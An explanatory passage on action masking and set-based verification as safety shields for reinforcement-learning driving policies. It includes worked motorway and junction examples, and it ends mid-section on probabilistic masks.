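# Action masking as a safety shield for reinforcement-learning driving policies

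## What an action mask is and where it sits in a driving system

An action mask is a filter that limits which actions a learned policy can choose at a given moment. In an automated car, the policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps the current traffic situation to a probability or a value for each of a few manoeuvres, such as keeping the lane or changing to the left. Before the policy picks a manoeuvre, separate software called the verifier checks each one and marks it with a one if it passes or a zero if it fails. This list of ones and zeros is the mask, and the policy can pick only manoeuvres marked one. Engineers use action masking so that a computer can learn driving decisions by trial and error, and later make them on the road, while conventional software controls which decisions are available.

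### Why a learned driver needs a filter

Learning by trial and error of this kind is called reinforcement learning. At each step the learning program, or agent, observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a number r, the reward. In *Automated Speed and Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which uses a typical driving set-up, the agent knows the state of the surrounding vehicles and the available lanes, and its actions include changing lanes, braking and accelerating. The vehicle it drives is called the ego vehicle. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between zero and one, makes later rewards count for less. The agent isn't told the right action for each state, so it has to find it by trying.

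A policy normally starts from random values, with no knowledge of the task, and the agent explores by selecting actions at random. This is dangerous on a motorway, where some of those actions steer the car into an occupied lane. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, observes that random exploration inherently contradicts a safety guarantee, and that most training of autonomous vehicles therefore takes place in computer simulation. But no simulator fully matches the real world, and a policy trained only in simulation must eventually drive in real traffic.

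A trained driving policy can still choose dangerous actions. Its network learns from the situations it met in training, and nothing guarantees how it will behave in others. *A New Approach for Tactical Decision Making in Lane Changing* (Yavas, Kumbasar and Ure, 2020) describes this as a general weakness of data-driven drivers. Familiar situations carry some risk too. According to *Elements of Effective Deep Reinforcement Learning towards Tactical Driving Decision Making* (2018), an agent that has learned to avoid a bad action may still trigger it, because its observations and the learned model both vary slightly. The paper proposes simple rules to filter out such actions "instead of only hoping the agent to learn to avoid those actions".

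Offline verification means proving the finished policy safe once, before anyone drives with it. Krasowski considers this infeasible for many driving tasks, because one would have to determine every traffic situation that could occur, check the policy in all of them, and start again after each update of the network. Online verification requires much less work because it checks only the few actions available to the car in its current state. An action mask is one way to use the result of that check.

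### One decision on a motorway

In this example, an ego vehicle drives at 35 m/s (126 km/h) in the middle of three lanes. It has three high-level actions: change left, keep the lane, or change right. Three other vehicles are relevant to the choice.

| Vehicle | Position relative to the ego vehicle | Speed | What happens if all speeds stay constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, middle lane | 90 m ahead | 30 m/s | The gap shrinks by 5 m/s and closes after 18 s |
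| Car, left lane | 35 m behind | 40 m/s | It gains 5 m/s and draws level after 7 s |
| Truck, right lane | 120 m ahead | 22 m/s | The ego vehicle gains 13 m/s and draws level after about 9 s |

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, 2020) describes a control loop for lane-change decisions, trained on recorded traffic from German motorways. The loop begins with the sensed state, which consists of 16 numbers. Twelve of them give the distance and relative speed of up to six surrounding vehicles within 150 m, one ahead and one behind in each of three lanes. The other four are the ego vehicle's speed, its acceleration, and its distances to the goal along and across the road. In the example, three of the six surrounding positions are occupied.

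The verifier receives the same information. It needs a concrete trajectory to check, so a planner generates one for each manoeuvre. The verifier compares each trajectory with the predicted occupancy of the other vehicles, meaning the area of road that each vehicle could cover under stated limits on its behaviour. If the left change fails this test and the other two manoeuvres pass, the mask is (0, 1, 1) in the order left, keep, right, and the allowed set contains "keep" and "right".

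The policy now chooses between the two remaining actions. It may well have scored the left lane change highest, since that is the quick way past the leader, but the mask has removed that option. The mask does not rank the actions it allows, so the policy must have learned that pulling in behind a truck at 22 m/s can be safe and still make poor progress. If all three mask entries had been zero, the car would have driven a fail-safe manoeuvre, a trajectory checked in advance for that case.

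The low-level planner, also conventional software, then supplies the trajectory that the car follows. This must be the trajectory that passed the check, or at least one that the check covers, because the check applies to a path through space and time. If the planner carried out "keep the lane" along a trajectory the check didn't cover, the car would perform an unverified manoeuvre. The car and traffic move, the agent receives its reward, and the loop repeats from the new state.

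The verifier need not run at every time step. The later city-driving system in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* (Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, 2022) calls it when the planned trajectory is about to run out, when the part of the road network open to the car changes, or when a lane change ends. Between calls, the car keeps following the planned trajectory.

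This approach depends on a short list of actions. With three manoeuvres, the verifier runs three checks. The city system combines three lane choices, three directions at the next junction and seven accelerations into 63 regular actions, which software can still work through. A policy that output steering angles and accelerations directly would have infinitely many actions, so the verifier could not test each one. Masking needs the whole set of safe actions before the policy chooses, and Krasowski notes that computing this set explicitly is often feasible only when the actions are discrete. A short list also limits the policy, which cannot choose a gentler or later lane change unless someone has included one.

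### What it means for an action to pass

The formal version of "passes the check" is a safety function φ, which takes a state and an action and returns a single digit:

φ(s, a) = 1 if the verifier can show that action a is safe in state s, and φ(s, a) = 0 otherwise.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this function to describe the whole family of methods to which masking belongs. They write A for the set of all actions, Aₛ(s) for the actions that are truly safe in state s, and Aᵩ(s) for those with φ(s, a) = 1. The three sets are nested:

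Aᵩ(s) ⊆ Aₛ(s) ⊆ A.

The first inclusion means that every verified action is safe, which follows from how the verifier works. Let R(s, a) be the set of all states that could really follow when the car takes action a in state s. Nobody can compute this set exactly for real traffic, so the verifier computes a larger set, R̂(s, a), that contains it. The verifier returns a one only if every state in R̂(s, a) meets the safety specification and also leaves the car a safe way to continue. Since R(s, a) lies inside R̂(s, a), every state that could really follow a verified action also meets both conditions, so the action is safe.

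The converse does not hold, because R̂(s, a) may include a collision that R(s, a) does not. The verifier then rejects an action that would have been safe. In the example, the driver in the left lane might have eased off the accelerator and let the ego vehicle in, but the verifier has to allow for the case in which he does not, so it returns a zero. Rejecting safe actions in this way is called conservatism, and any method that errs only on the side of caution will do it to some extent.

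How conservative a filter is depends on what counts as "truly safe". *CARVE* (2026), a proposal for repairing rejected manoeuvres, uses the term "false vetoes" for cases in which a filter ruled out a manoeuvre although the human drivers in recorded traffic had resolved the situation. These cases show that filters can be stricter than people, but not quite that the filters were wrong. The verifier has to cover everything the other driver might have done, while a recording only proves that the manoeuvre went well once with that particular driver.

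The car must always keep a safe way to continue. A car travelling at 30 m/s one metre behind a stationary lorry has not yet hit anything, but no action can prevent a collision. Krasowski and colleagues therefore define a provably safe state as one with at least one verified action, and they require every state reachable through a verified action to be provably safe too. The guarantee follows by induction. If the car starts in a provably safe state, it can take a verified action, and every state that can result is safe and has a verified action of its own, so the car stays safe until the end of the episode. This guarantee depends on the car starting in a provably safe state and on R̂ containing R at every step. If another vehicle does something that the model behind R̂ left out, R̂ no longer contains R and the guarantee no longer holds.

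### Three ways to use the check, and how much each promise is worth

A system can apply φ at different points in the loop. Action masking applies it before the policy chooses, so the policy never outputs an unsafe action. Action replacement applies it afterwards and swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, which may be unrelated to the one the policy chose. Action projection also acts afterwards, but moves the unsafe action to the nearest safe one, which requires a measure of distance between actions. Replacement is a familiar method in driving. In *Lane Change Decision-Making through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the policy proposes a lane change, and if the predicted distance to a neighbouring car falls below a threshold, the low-level controller rejects the change and the car continues on its current trajectory.

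Whichever of these a designer picks, the strength of the safety guarantee depends on the verifier. The weakest protection, soft penalties, uses no verifier. The reward penalises unsafe behaviour, and the policy learns to avoid it most of the time. The reward that Krasowski and colleagues used on the motorway includes +100 for reaching the goal and −100 for a collision. On those two terms alone, a manoeuvre that raises the chance of reaching the goal by ten percentage points and the chance of a crash by five increases the expected reward. A larger crash penalty would still leave the policy trading collision risk against other rewards, and the policy would still have to experience crashes, or at least near misses, to learn how heavily they are penalised. The motorway system keeps the penalty in the reward but relies on the mask for the safety guarantee.

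Probabilistic guarantees bound the risk of a safety violation. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a shield for automated valet parking that overrides the car's commands when the probability of violating a safety specification, here avoiding collisions with pedestrians, exceeds a state-dependent threshold. *Towards Responsible AI* acknowledges that the method does not enforce safety with full reliability, but the car interrupts its driving less because it does not brake hard for every remote possibility. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same trade-off in a grid world where the agent can slip into lava. With risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent earned a high reward early in training and committed few violations. Without a shield, it also reached a reasonable reward but kept committing violations throughout training. A grid world is much simpler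 than a motorway, but the unshielded result is relevant to soft penalties because it shows that a policy can perform its task well without being safe.

Under a hard guarantee, safety constraints are never violated, during training or afterwards, as long as the model holds. Krasowski and colleagues use the term "provably safe" only for guarantees of this kind, which require a model that covers all safety-relevant behaviour, with bounded errors and disturbances. If a disturbance can be arbitrarily large, as it can under a normal distribution, only a probabilistic guarantee is possible. Hard guarantees also slow the vehicle down. Krasowski and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which a vehicle must reach a goal while an obstacle crosses its path. The vehicle clips the obstacle under soft constraints, but under a hard guarantee it slows down, lets the obstacle pass and arrives later.

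Even a hard guarantee does not cover every collision. A car standing in a queue cannot prevent the driver behind from running into it. Researchers therefore usually aim for legal safety, which means that the ego vehicle does not cause a collision, though others may still cause one. In the city system, Krasowski and colleagues do not count a crash against the ego vehicle if another road user causes it by disregarding the traffic rules. This is a sensible standard, and about the only one a car in dense traffic can meet, but a passenger may still be hurt in a "provably safe" car. Some researchers use the term legal safety more broadly. Krasowski, for example, defines it by the traffic rules as a whole, so avoiding collisions is only part of it.

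### Where the idea came from

Masking was used in games before it was used in driving. Programs for strategy games such as StarCraft II and Dota 2 choose from a very large list of moves, most of which the rules forbid at any given moment. The list for Dota 2 has 1,837,080 entries, and a forbidden move might be buying an item without enough gold. Developers masked forbidden moves so that the program would not keep choosing them, but they usually described the method in a few sentences at most. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) analysed masking in detail and compared it with the obvious alternative, a penalty for each invalid move. As the space of invalid moves grew, the penalised agents struggled to find even a first reward, while the masked agents still solved the task.

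The analogy with driving is limited because a game's rules determine which moves are invalid, and an invalid move usually does nothing. A driving mask instead depends on predicting which manoeuvres would be unsafe over the next two seconds, and a wrong entry can cause a crash.

Researchers working on lane changing began using masking around 2017 and called it Q-masking. Q is the value that some learning algorithms assign to each action in each state, and the mask removes actions before the algorithm picks the one with the highest value. The first masks used simple rules. *High-level decision making for safe and reasonable autonomous lane changing* (Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues, 2018) used a physical criterion, the safe braking distance, to decide which lane changes to remove. The motorway system of 2020 grew out of that work.

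Shielding came from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically. In 2018 Alshiekh and colleagues built what they called a shield from formulas in temporal logic, a language for statements such as "this never happens". In the version that Krasowski and colleagues describe, the agent submits a ranked list of actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. This is a form of replacement, but the word "shield" has since taken on a broader meaning. Bista's open textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a runtime module that rejects or modifies unsafe actions, and counts an action mask as the version for discrete choices. The lava experiment used this kind of shield, applying a mask of true and false entries at every training step.

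Krasowski and colleagues' survey of the field found 47 works with hard guarantees, 18 of them applied to driving. Of those 18, six used masking, seven replacement and five projection, so masking was one of three methods in regular use, not the standard one. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) objects that much of the driving work relies on fixed rules that ignore the agent's current state. That criticism is fair for the simpler masks, but not for the motorway and city systems, whose verifiers compute each mask from the current positions and speeds of the surrounding vehicles.

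## Checking a manoeuvre against everything other vehicles could do

Most of the uncertainty about what could follow a manoeuvre comes from other drivers. The motorway verifier that Krasowski and colleagues built in 2020 therefore computes the areas each surrounding vehicle could occupy over the next few seconds. A manoeuvre passes if the ego vehicle stays clear of these areas and ends in a state from which it can remain safe. This is called set-based verification because it checks a set of possible futures rather than the single future of an ordinary forecast.

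### From a manoeuvre to a trajectory

The verifier first discards actions that make no sense in the current lane, such as a left change from the leftmost lane. For each remaining action, the planner generates trajectories that last between 0.2 and 2.7 s and finish within 2 m of the reference path, at various speeds around the one the car needs to reach its goal. The planner drops those the car could not physically drive and picks the best of the rest with a cost function. "Keep the lane" follows the middle of the lane, and a lane change takes 2 s.

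Once a lane change starts, the motorway system blocks every other action until the car points within 0.2 rad (about 11 degrees) of the new lane's direction and its centre is less than a quarter of a lane width from that lane's centreline. The car cannot abandon the lane change after one second, so the check has to cover the whole manoeuvre.

### Which behaviour to expect from other drivers

The simplest prediction assumes that everyone does the most likely thing, such as holding their speed. That is good enough for planning a comfortable drive, but if a driver does something unlikely, the ego vehicle may no longer be able to avoid a collision. One could instead predict everything a vehicle could physically do. Koschi (2021) points out in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning* that a car could then never safely pass oncoming traffic on a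 two-lane road, because any oncoming driver could swerve across the centre line.

Koschi's choice lies between the two. He predicts every movement that is physically possible and legal, and calls these the acceptable behaviours. Emergency braking, full acceleration and abrupt lane changes count as acceptable, but driving at 120 km/h through a town does not. This fits the idea of legal safety, because if the ego vehicle stays clear of every movement that others may lawfully make, a crash can happen only if someone else breaks a rule.

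One objection to assuming that other drivers obey traffic rules is that they often break them. Koschi and Althoff (2020) reply in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* that a guarantee under legal assumptions is better than none, and that most probabilistic predictions offer none. They also allow for some common offences. Their default settings, for example, assume that other vehicles may exceed the speed limit by 20%.

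### The area a vehicle could reach

The motorway verifier gets its predictions from a program called SPOT, short for Set-Based Prediction Of Traffic Participants. Koschi and Althoff (2017), in *SPOT*, describe how it turns such limits into an area of road. It starts with a single physical limit, the greatest acceleration a that a vehicle can reach in any direction, braking included. If the vehicle is now at (x₀, y₀) and moves with velocity (vₓ, vᵧ), then after t seconds its reference point must lie inside a circle with

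centre (x₀ + vₓ·t, y₀ + vᵧ·t) and radius ½·a·t².

The circle's centre is the point the vehicle would reach at constant velocity, and its radius is the furthest the vehicle could get from that point by braking, accelerating or steering. In the motorway example, the car in the left lane travels at 40 m/s. With an acceleration limit of 8 m/s², the default for vehicles in the 2020 version of the method, the car will be within 4 m of a point 40 m ahead after one second. The radius grows to 16 m after two seconds and 100 m after five.

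Because of this growth, set-based verification works only over short horizons. A five-second prediction would cover so much of the road that few manoeuvres could pass the check. Koschi and Althoff therefore suggest planning on two horizons. The long-term plan uses an ordinary forecast of likely behaviour, and the formal check covers only the first part of that plan, with a fail-safe manoeuvre attached.

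Even over two seconds, the circle is too large. It extends beyond the edge of the road and allows for forward acceleration that no ordinary engine could deliver at motorway speed. SPOT therefore computes a second area that follows the lanes. This area assumes that a vehicle does not reverse, stays in lanes that run in its own direction, and exceeds the speed limit by no more than the slack. It also assumes limited engine power, so above a switching speed, 7 m/s by default, the available acceleration is inversely proportional to speed. At 40 m/s this leaves 8 × 7/40 = 1.4 m/s². After two seconds, the car in the left lane can be only about 3 m ahead of its constant-speed position, compared with 16 m in the circle. It can still be 16 m behind that position, because braking does not depend on engine power.

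Other drivers must also keep a safe distance when they follow the ego vehicle or merge in front of it, so SPOT removes the places where they would break that rule. Without this step, the prediction would always include a car in the next lane cutting in directly ahead, and the ego vehicle could hardly drive beside another car.

The predicted occupancy is the overlap of the areas these limits allow. Each area contains every position the vehicle could lawfully reach, so the overlap does too. Adding another traffic rule can only shrink the prediction, so leaving one out makes it larger than necessary but still safe.

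SPOT computes these areas for intervals of time, because a check at separate instants could miss a crash. At 35 m/s the ego vehicle moves almost 9 m in a quarter of a second, about twice the length of a car, so it could pass through a crossing vehicle between two snapshots. For each interval, SPOT draws a six-cornered polygon around the circle at the start, the circle at the end and everything in between, then enlarges it by half the vehicle's length and width in each direction. To account for uncertain measurements, the calculation starts from a range of possible positions and speeds instead of a single reading.

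When a driver visibly breaks one of the assumed rules, SPOT drops or loosens that rule for that driver alone. For example, if a car enters a lane against the direction of traffic, SPOT extends the car's predicted occupancy to such lanes. The larger occupancy leaves the ego vehicle less room but again covers what the driver might do next. SPOT can make this correction only after the first violation, which takes the driver outside the previously predicted area.

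The 2020 version also covers road users that the sensors cannot see. It adds a phantom (an imaginary vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian) just out of sight at every relevant edge of the field of view, and predicts its movement as it does for visible road users. In a simulation of a city junction with a sensor range of 33 m, two cars and a cyclist blocked part of the view, and the method added three moving phantom vehicles, two phantom cyclists and 24 stationary phantom obstacles.

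Koschi and Althoff tested this version in a BMW on public roads near Munich in March 2019. Over four drives of 17 km each, predicting two seconds ahead took 9.86 ms on average, which is fast enough to use while driving. They planned the ego vehicle's trajectories afterwards from the recorded data, because the authorities had not yet approved automated driving with the system. In all but a few situations, they found a new trajectory that avoided all predicted occupancies. In their earlier tests on recordings of 1,074 vehicles and 400 pedestrians, the real movements always stayed inside the predicted occupancies. These results support the chosen limits, but recordings cannot prove that a driver will never exceed them.

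Researchers disagree about how much room such predictions leave for manoeuvring. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) accepts that worst-case prediction guarantees safety but calls it overly conservative, whereas Koschi and Althoff say their car had enough free space even on busy multi-lane roads. Traffic density probably explains much of the difference. Krasowski and colleagues report that their motorway agent drove more cautiously than people do, especially in dense traffic, where the predicted areas left it little room.

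### Why the end state matters

For each time interval of the trajectory, the verifier compares the area the ego vehicle covers with the predicted areas that other vehicles could cover, and it rejects the action if they overlap in any interval. Passing this overlap test shows only that the car is safe until the trajectory ends, because a collision could be unavoidable immediately afterwards.

Pek and Althoff (2018), in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, give the example of an ego vehicle travelling through a town at 8.3 m/s (30 km/h) that is to overtake a slower car and pull in behind a faster one. They plan two 3.5 s overtaking trajectories. One ends 37.2 m along the lane at 10.3 m/s, and the other ends at 39.9 m and 11.1 m/s. Both avoid every predicted occupancy throughout, but the small difference in how they end means that only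 the first is safe.

A rough calculation with the paper's values shows why. The car in front starts 43.8 m along the lane at 11.1 m/s. If it brakes at once at 8 m/s², it stops after 7.7 m, at 51.5 m. These positions refer to the centres of the cars, which are 3 m long, so the ego vehicle's centre must stop at 48.5 m or earlier. From the end of the first trajectory, the ego vehicle needs 9.7 m to stop, including a reaction time of 0.3 s, and stops at 46.9 m. From the end of the second, it needs 11 m, which would take it to 50.9 m, so it would hit the car in front.

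Pek and Althoff capture the difference with the invariably safe set. A state belongs to this set at time t if it is collision-free and the car has at least one way to continue from it without a collision at any later time, under the assumptions behind the prediction. Since nobody can check an infinite future moment by moment, they build the set backwards in time. If the vehicle in front has stopped, standing still behind it is legally safe and will stay so. A moment earlier, a state is safe if the car can reach that standstill from it without a collision. Repeating this step gives the safe states for each earlier time.

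Computing the largest possible invariably safe set takes too long in most traffic situations, so Pek and Althoff compute a smaller one with two formulas. One finds the states that leave enough room to brake behind the vehicle ahead, and the other finds those that leave enough room to swerve into the next lane. In the overtaking example, calculating the set and checking the end state took less than 0.3 ms. The set's boundary was never more than 3.1 m inside an outer limit for the largest set, which was computed with a much slower method. The smaller set therefore excludes few safe states, at least in this example.

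The motorway verifier uses a simpler method, appending full braking to the end of each planned trajectory and checking whether the car could stop safely from there. The car never drives this braking trajectory. The system normally chooses a new action before the braking would begin, and if no action passes, a separate fail-safe controller takes over.

Koschi and Althoff tried a version of this idea on a real car in November 2018. A self-driving BMW followed a path through a car park at 2 m/s, and its planned trajectories ignored pedestrians. The system added braking to each trajectory so that the car would stop within 1.6 s, and executed the result only if it avoided everywhere a pedestrian could be. When a pedestrian stood in the way, no new trajectory passed this check, so the car followed the last one that had passed, including the added braking, and stopped. It drove on a few seconds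 later, when the pedestrian had left.

A manoeuvre can also end safely without the car stopping. On a motorway, the car could hand over to an adaptive cruise controller, which follows the vehicle ahead at a distance, if engineers have proved that this controller always keeps a safe gap. *SanDRA* (2025) gives this as an example of an invariably safe state. That system applies the same kind of verification to driving actions suggested by a large language model. It checks the candidate actions in order and returns the first that passes, whereas an action mask requires checking all of them.

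### How much room the example needs

When two vehicles drive in the same lane, a formula gives the distance that the one behind must keep. Suppose the vehicle in front brakes fully until it stops, and the one behind does the same after a reaction time t. The follower then needs a gap of at least

d = (vf² − vl²)/(2a) + vf·t,

where vf is the follower's speed, vl is the leader's speed and a is the deceleration of both. The formula is the difference between two stopping distances. The leader covers vl²/(2a) before it stops, while the follower covers vf·t before it begins to brake and vf²/(2a) afterwards.

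Krasowski and colleagues use a = 11.5 m/s², based on typical values for mid-sized cars, and t = 0.32 s. In the motorway example, the ego vehicle at 35 m/s follows a leader at 30 m/s. It needs 14.1 m for the difference in speed and 11.2 m for the reaction, or about 25 m in total, and the gap is 90 m. The motorway system uses this formula to penalise the agent for driving too close, while the verifier uses predicted areas. Within one lane, both address the same danger, so the formula is convenient for working through the example by hand.

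What follows is a simplified illustration. It treats all gaps as running from bumper to bumper, keeps the ego vehicle at 35 m/s until it brakes, and assumes that the vehicle ahead brakes fully from the first moment. Suppose the ego vehicle commits to a manoeuvre for T seconds and can brake only afterwards. It then needs a gap of

v·T + v²/(2a) − vl²/(2a),

where v is its own speed. This is the safe-distance formula with the reaction time replaced by the commitment time.

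| Manoeuvre | Other vehicle | Commitment | Gap available | Gap needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change right | Leader, middle lane | 2 s | 90 m | 84 m | Passes |
| Change right | Truck, right lane | 2 s | 120 m | 102 m | Passes |
| Change left | Leader, middle lane | 2 s | 90 m | 84 m | Passes |
| Change left | Car behind, left lane | 2 s | 25 m at the end | 29 m | Fails |
| Keep the lane | Leader, middle lane | 0.4 s | 90 m | 28 m | Passes |
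| Keep the lane | Leader, middle lane | 2.7 s | 90 m | 109 m | Fails |

The lane change to the right passes both of its tests. One test is against the leader in the middle lane, because part of the ego vehicle remains in that lane for most of the change, and the other is against the truck, because the ego vehicle ends up behind it. The margin to the leader is only 6 m, even though the vehicles start 90 m apart, because the ego vehicle covers 70 m before it can brake.

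The left change would pass if the verifier checked only the present gap. The car in the left lane is 35 m behind, and at 40 m/s it would need 29 m to stop safely behind a vehicle that brakes from 35 m/s. But it gains 5 m every second, so only 25 m remain when the change ends after 2 s. If the ego vehicle then had to brake hard, the other driver could not stop in time, and the ego vehicle would have caused the crash by pulling in too close.

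This calculation is still lenient, because it assumes the other car stays at 40 m/s. If its driver accelerates as much as SPOT's default engine limit allows, the car reaches almost 43 m/s after 2 s. The gap is then about 22 m and the car needs 40 m, so the left change fails.

Whether keeping the lane passes the check depends on how long the car commits to it. With a new check every 0.4 s, the car needs a gap of 28 m and has 90 m. If it could not brake for 2.7 s, the full planning horizon of the motorway system, it would need 109 m in the same traffic, because each extra second of commitment adds the 35 m the car travels in that time. Slowing down would reduce the required gap, but not enough. If the car needed to average 35 m/s to reach its goal, the lowest final speed in the planner's range would be about 31 m/s. Slowing to that speed over 2.7 s would require 92 m, still 2 m more than the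 car has. The planner can also generate shorter trajectories, so the real system need not be this strict.

Checking more often therefore makes the verifier less conservative without making it less safe. With a check every 0.4 s, the mask for (left, keep, right) is (0, 1, 1). At constant speeds, the car could stay in its lane for about another 12 s before the gap to the leader shrank to 28 m. With a fixed commitment of 2.7 s, the mask would be (0, 0, 1), and the only regular action left would be to pull in behind the truck. Frequent checks need a faster computer, and they would not help with lane changes as long as the car has to finish every lane change it starts.

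### Lanes and junctions in the city

In a city, other vehicles also approach from the side, so being able to stop behind the car in front is no longer enough. The city verifier that Krasowski and colleagues built in 2022 has one test for the lane and another for the junction. As on the motorway, it first discards meaningless actions: changes to a lane that does not exist, turns that the road does not permit, and any new action while a lane change is in progress. For each remaining action, the planner produces 0.4 s of normal driving and attaches a fail-safe manoeuvre.

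There are two fail-safe manoeuvres. In one, the car brakes at 8 m/s² until it stops. In the other, it accelerates at up to 8 m/s² until it has left the junction completely, and then brakes to a stop. Driving on can be safer when the car is too close to a junction to stop before it, because braking would leave it standing in the path of crossing traffic. Krasowski and colleagues use only these two manoeuvres to save computing time, since training requires a very large number of checks.

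The lane test uses the braking part of Pek and Althoff's invariably safe set, the invariably safe braking set. A state with position s along the lane and speed v belongs to this set if

s ≤ sⱼ − d(v) and v ≤ vmax,

where sⱼ is any position that the vehicle ahead could occupy at that time, d(v) is the safe distance to it and vmax is the speed limit. Because the first condition must hold for every possible sⱼ, the vehicle's rearmost predicted position decides the result. Pek and Althoff's version of the safe distance allows the two vehicles to have different braking limits. It also reduces the ego vehicle's braking in bends, where the tyres need part of their grip for cornering.

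An action passes the lane test only if its whole trajectory, including the fail-safe manoeuvre, stays inside this set. If the car keeps its lane, the test covers only the vehicles ahead. For a lane change, it covers the vehicles ahead in the current lane and all vehicles in the target lane. Unlike in the motorway system, the car can also abort a lane change that has become unsafe and carry out the fail-safe manoeuvre.

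Leaving out swerving makes the check faster and more conservative. Pek and Althoff describe a case in which an ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s and a car doing 13.5 m/s cuts in 15 m ahead. Braking alone would require a gap of nearly 20 m, but the ego vehicle can still escape into the free lane to its left if it reacts within 0.15 s. This state is therefore in their full safe set but not in the set based on braking alone.

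For the junction test, the verifier identifies conflict zones for every vehicle within 50 m. These are the stretches where the lanes the other vehicle could take cross the ego vehicle's lane. SPOT predicts the earliest time the other vehicle could reach each zone, and the verifier treats the zone as occupied from then on. An action passes if its trajectory, including the fail-safe manoeuvre, never enters a zone when it might be occupied.

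In another simplified example, the ego vehicle is 4.5 m long and approaches a junction at 6 m/s. The conflict zone begins 3 m ahead of its front bumper and is 4 m long. The car covers 2.4 m during the 0.4 s of normal driving, and braking from 6 m/s at 8 m/s² takes another 2.3 m. It would stop with its front bumper 1.7 m inside the zone, so braking fails if any other vehicle could ever get there. To clear the zone, the front bumper has to travel 11.5 m, which takes about 1.3 s in total if the car accelerates at 8 m/s² after the first 0.4 s. The action passes the junction test if crossing traffic needs at least 2 s to arrive, and fails if it could arrive in 1 s.

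The car would leave the zone at about 13.5 m/s and need another 11 m or so to stop, so there must also be enough free road beyond the junction, which the lane test checks. The verifier records each action together with its fail-safe manoeuvre, and the same pair must pass both tests. An action fails if it is safe in its lane only with braking and safe at the junction only with acceleration. The second manoeuvre also requires a car that can accelerate quickly, since 8 m/s² corresponds to reaching 100 km/h from a standstill in 3.5 s.

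The junction test does not rely on other drivers to cooperate, but it also does not account for priority. The verifier ignores traffic lights and signs, so a car that would have to wait at a red light can still count as blocking a conflict zone. At a complex T-junction in Aachen, the ego vehicle mostly stopped, and Krasowski and colleagues left that location out of the study. They expect the verifier to become less conservative once it includes more traffic rules. The 2020 version of SPOT can already exclude movements that would violate another vehicle's right of way, if the car's map and sensors supply the necessary information.

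## Other ways to judge an action, and what each guarantees

An action mask works the same way whatever software sets its ones and zeros. Set-based verification, which allows for everything other drivers could lawfully do, is one of the stricter options. Researchers have also built masks from distance rules, probability estimates, mathematical proofs and neural networks. Wang and Althoff compare 29 driving studies in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis* and conclude that the guarantee depends heavily on how a method predicts other traffic. Many methods assume that other drivers behave in a fixed way or do whatever is most likely, so their safety claim no longer holds once a driver does something else.

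### Distance rules

The simplest masks remove actions that are pointless or plainly illegal. *Tactical Decision Making for Emergency Vehicles Based on A Combinational Learning Method* (2020), for example, rejects a lane change to the right from the rightmost lane and an acceleration beyond the maximum speed. If the mask rejects the highest-valued action, the vehicle takes the next-highest. The paper compares this with the Q-masking that Mukadam and colleagues used in 2017. To avoid collisions, it relies on a separate safety mask made up of the checks built into SUMO, the traffic simulator in which the policy trains. A real car would need a replacement for those checks.

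*Elements of Effective Deep Reinforcement Learning towards Tactical Driving Decision Making* also restricts its rules to actions that are easy to recognise as bad, and leaves complex situations to the policy. This keeps the rules short, but the car has no protection in situations they do not list.

A distance rule depends on a prediction of how other cars will move. *Lane Change Decision-Making through Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a fixed threshold and assumes that neighbouring cars keep their present speed and lane. The motorway example shows why this rule cannot assure the "absolute security" that the paper claims for it. In that example, the left change ends 25 m ahead of a faster car that needs 29 m to stop safely if the ego vehicle brakes hard. A 20 m threshold would allow this change. Raising the threshold to 30 m would prevent it, but would also rule out a lane change 20 m ahead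 of a car travelling at the ego vehicle's own speed, which needs only about 11 m. No single threshold gives the right result in both cases, and none accounts for a driver who moves into the same gap from the other side.

Mirchevska and colleagues instead use the safe braking distance, which depends on the speeds of both vehicles. Their policy is a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action, and it takes only 13 numbers as input. On simulated motorways, it learned to stay close to a desired speed without causing a collision and outperformed a complex rule-based driver.

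Wang and Althoff list this mask as safe for an infinite time, based on physical limits and traffic rules. They list no guarantee for two other studies, one that uses a constant gap and one that uses a distance that assumes constant speed. The safe braking distance can support a lasting guarantee because a follower that keeps it can always stop behind the vehicle ahead. The guarantee depends on the braking limits and reaction time in the safe-distance formula, so the distance is too short if the ego vehicle brakes less well than the formula assumes, for instance on ice.

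Safe distances within a lane do not cover crossing traffic. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017, gives more general rules for driving without causing accidents. Zhang and colleagues (2022) combined it with a deep Q-network at junctions, but Wang and Althoff class the method as action replacement, not masking. They also list no guarantee for it, because the method assumes that braking is always safe, which is not true at junctions. A mask that relied on this assumption would have the same weakness.

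### Predictions with a margin for error

Turning left across traffic at a junction without signs is hard to handle with a fixed rule. In dense traffic, a driver may have to accept a gap with only a few metres to spare, while in sparse traffic, waiting for a larger one adds little delay. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2018) let a deep Q-network learn this choice while a mask based on probabilistic prediction limits its actions. The car starts from a standstill and has four actions: wait, or go with an acceleration of 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 m/s².

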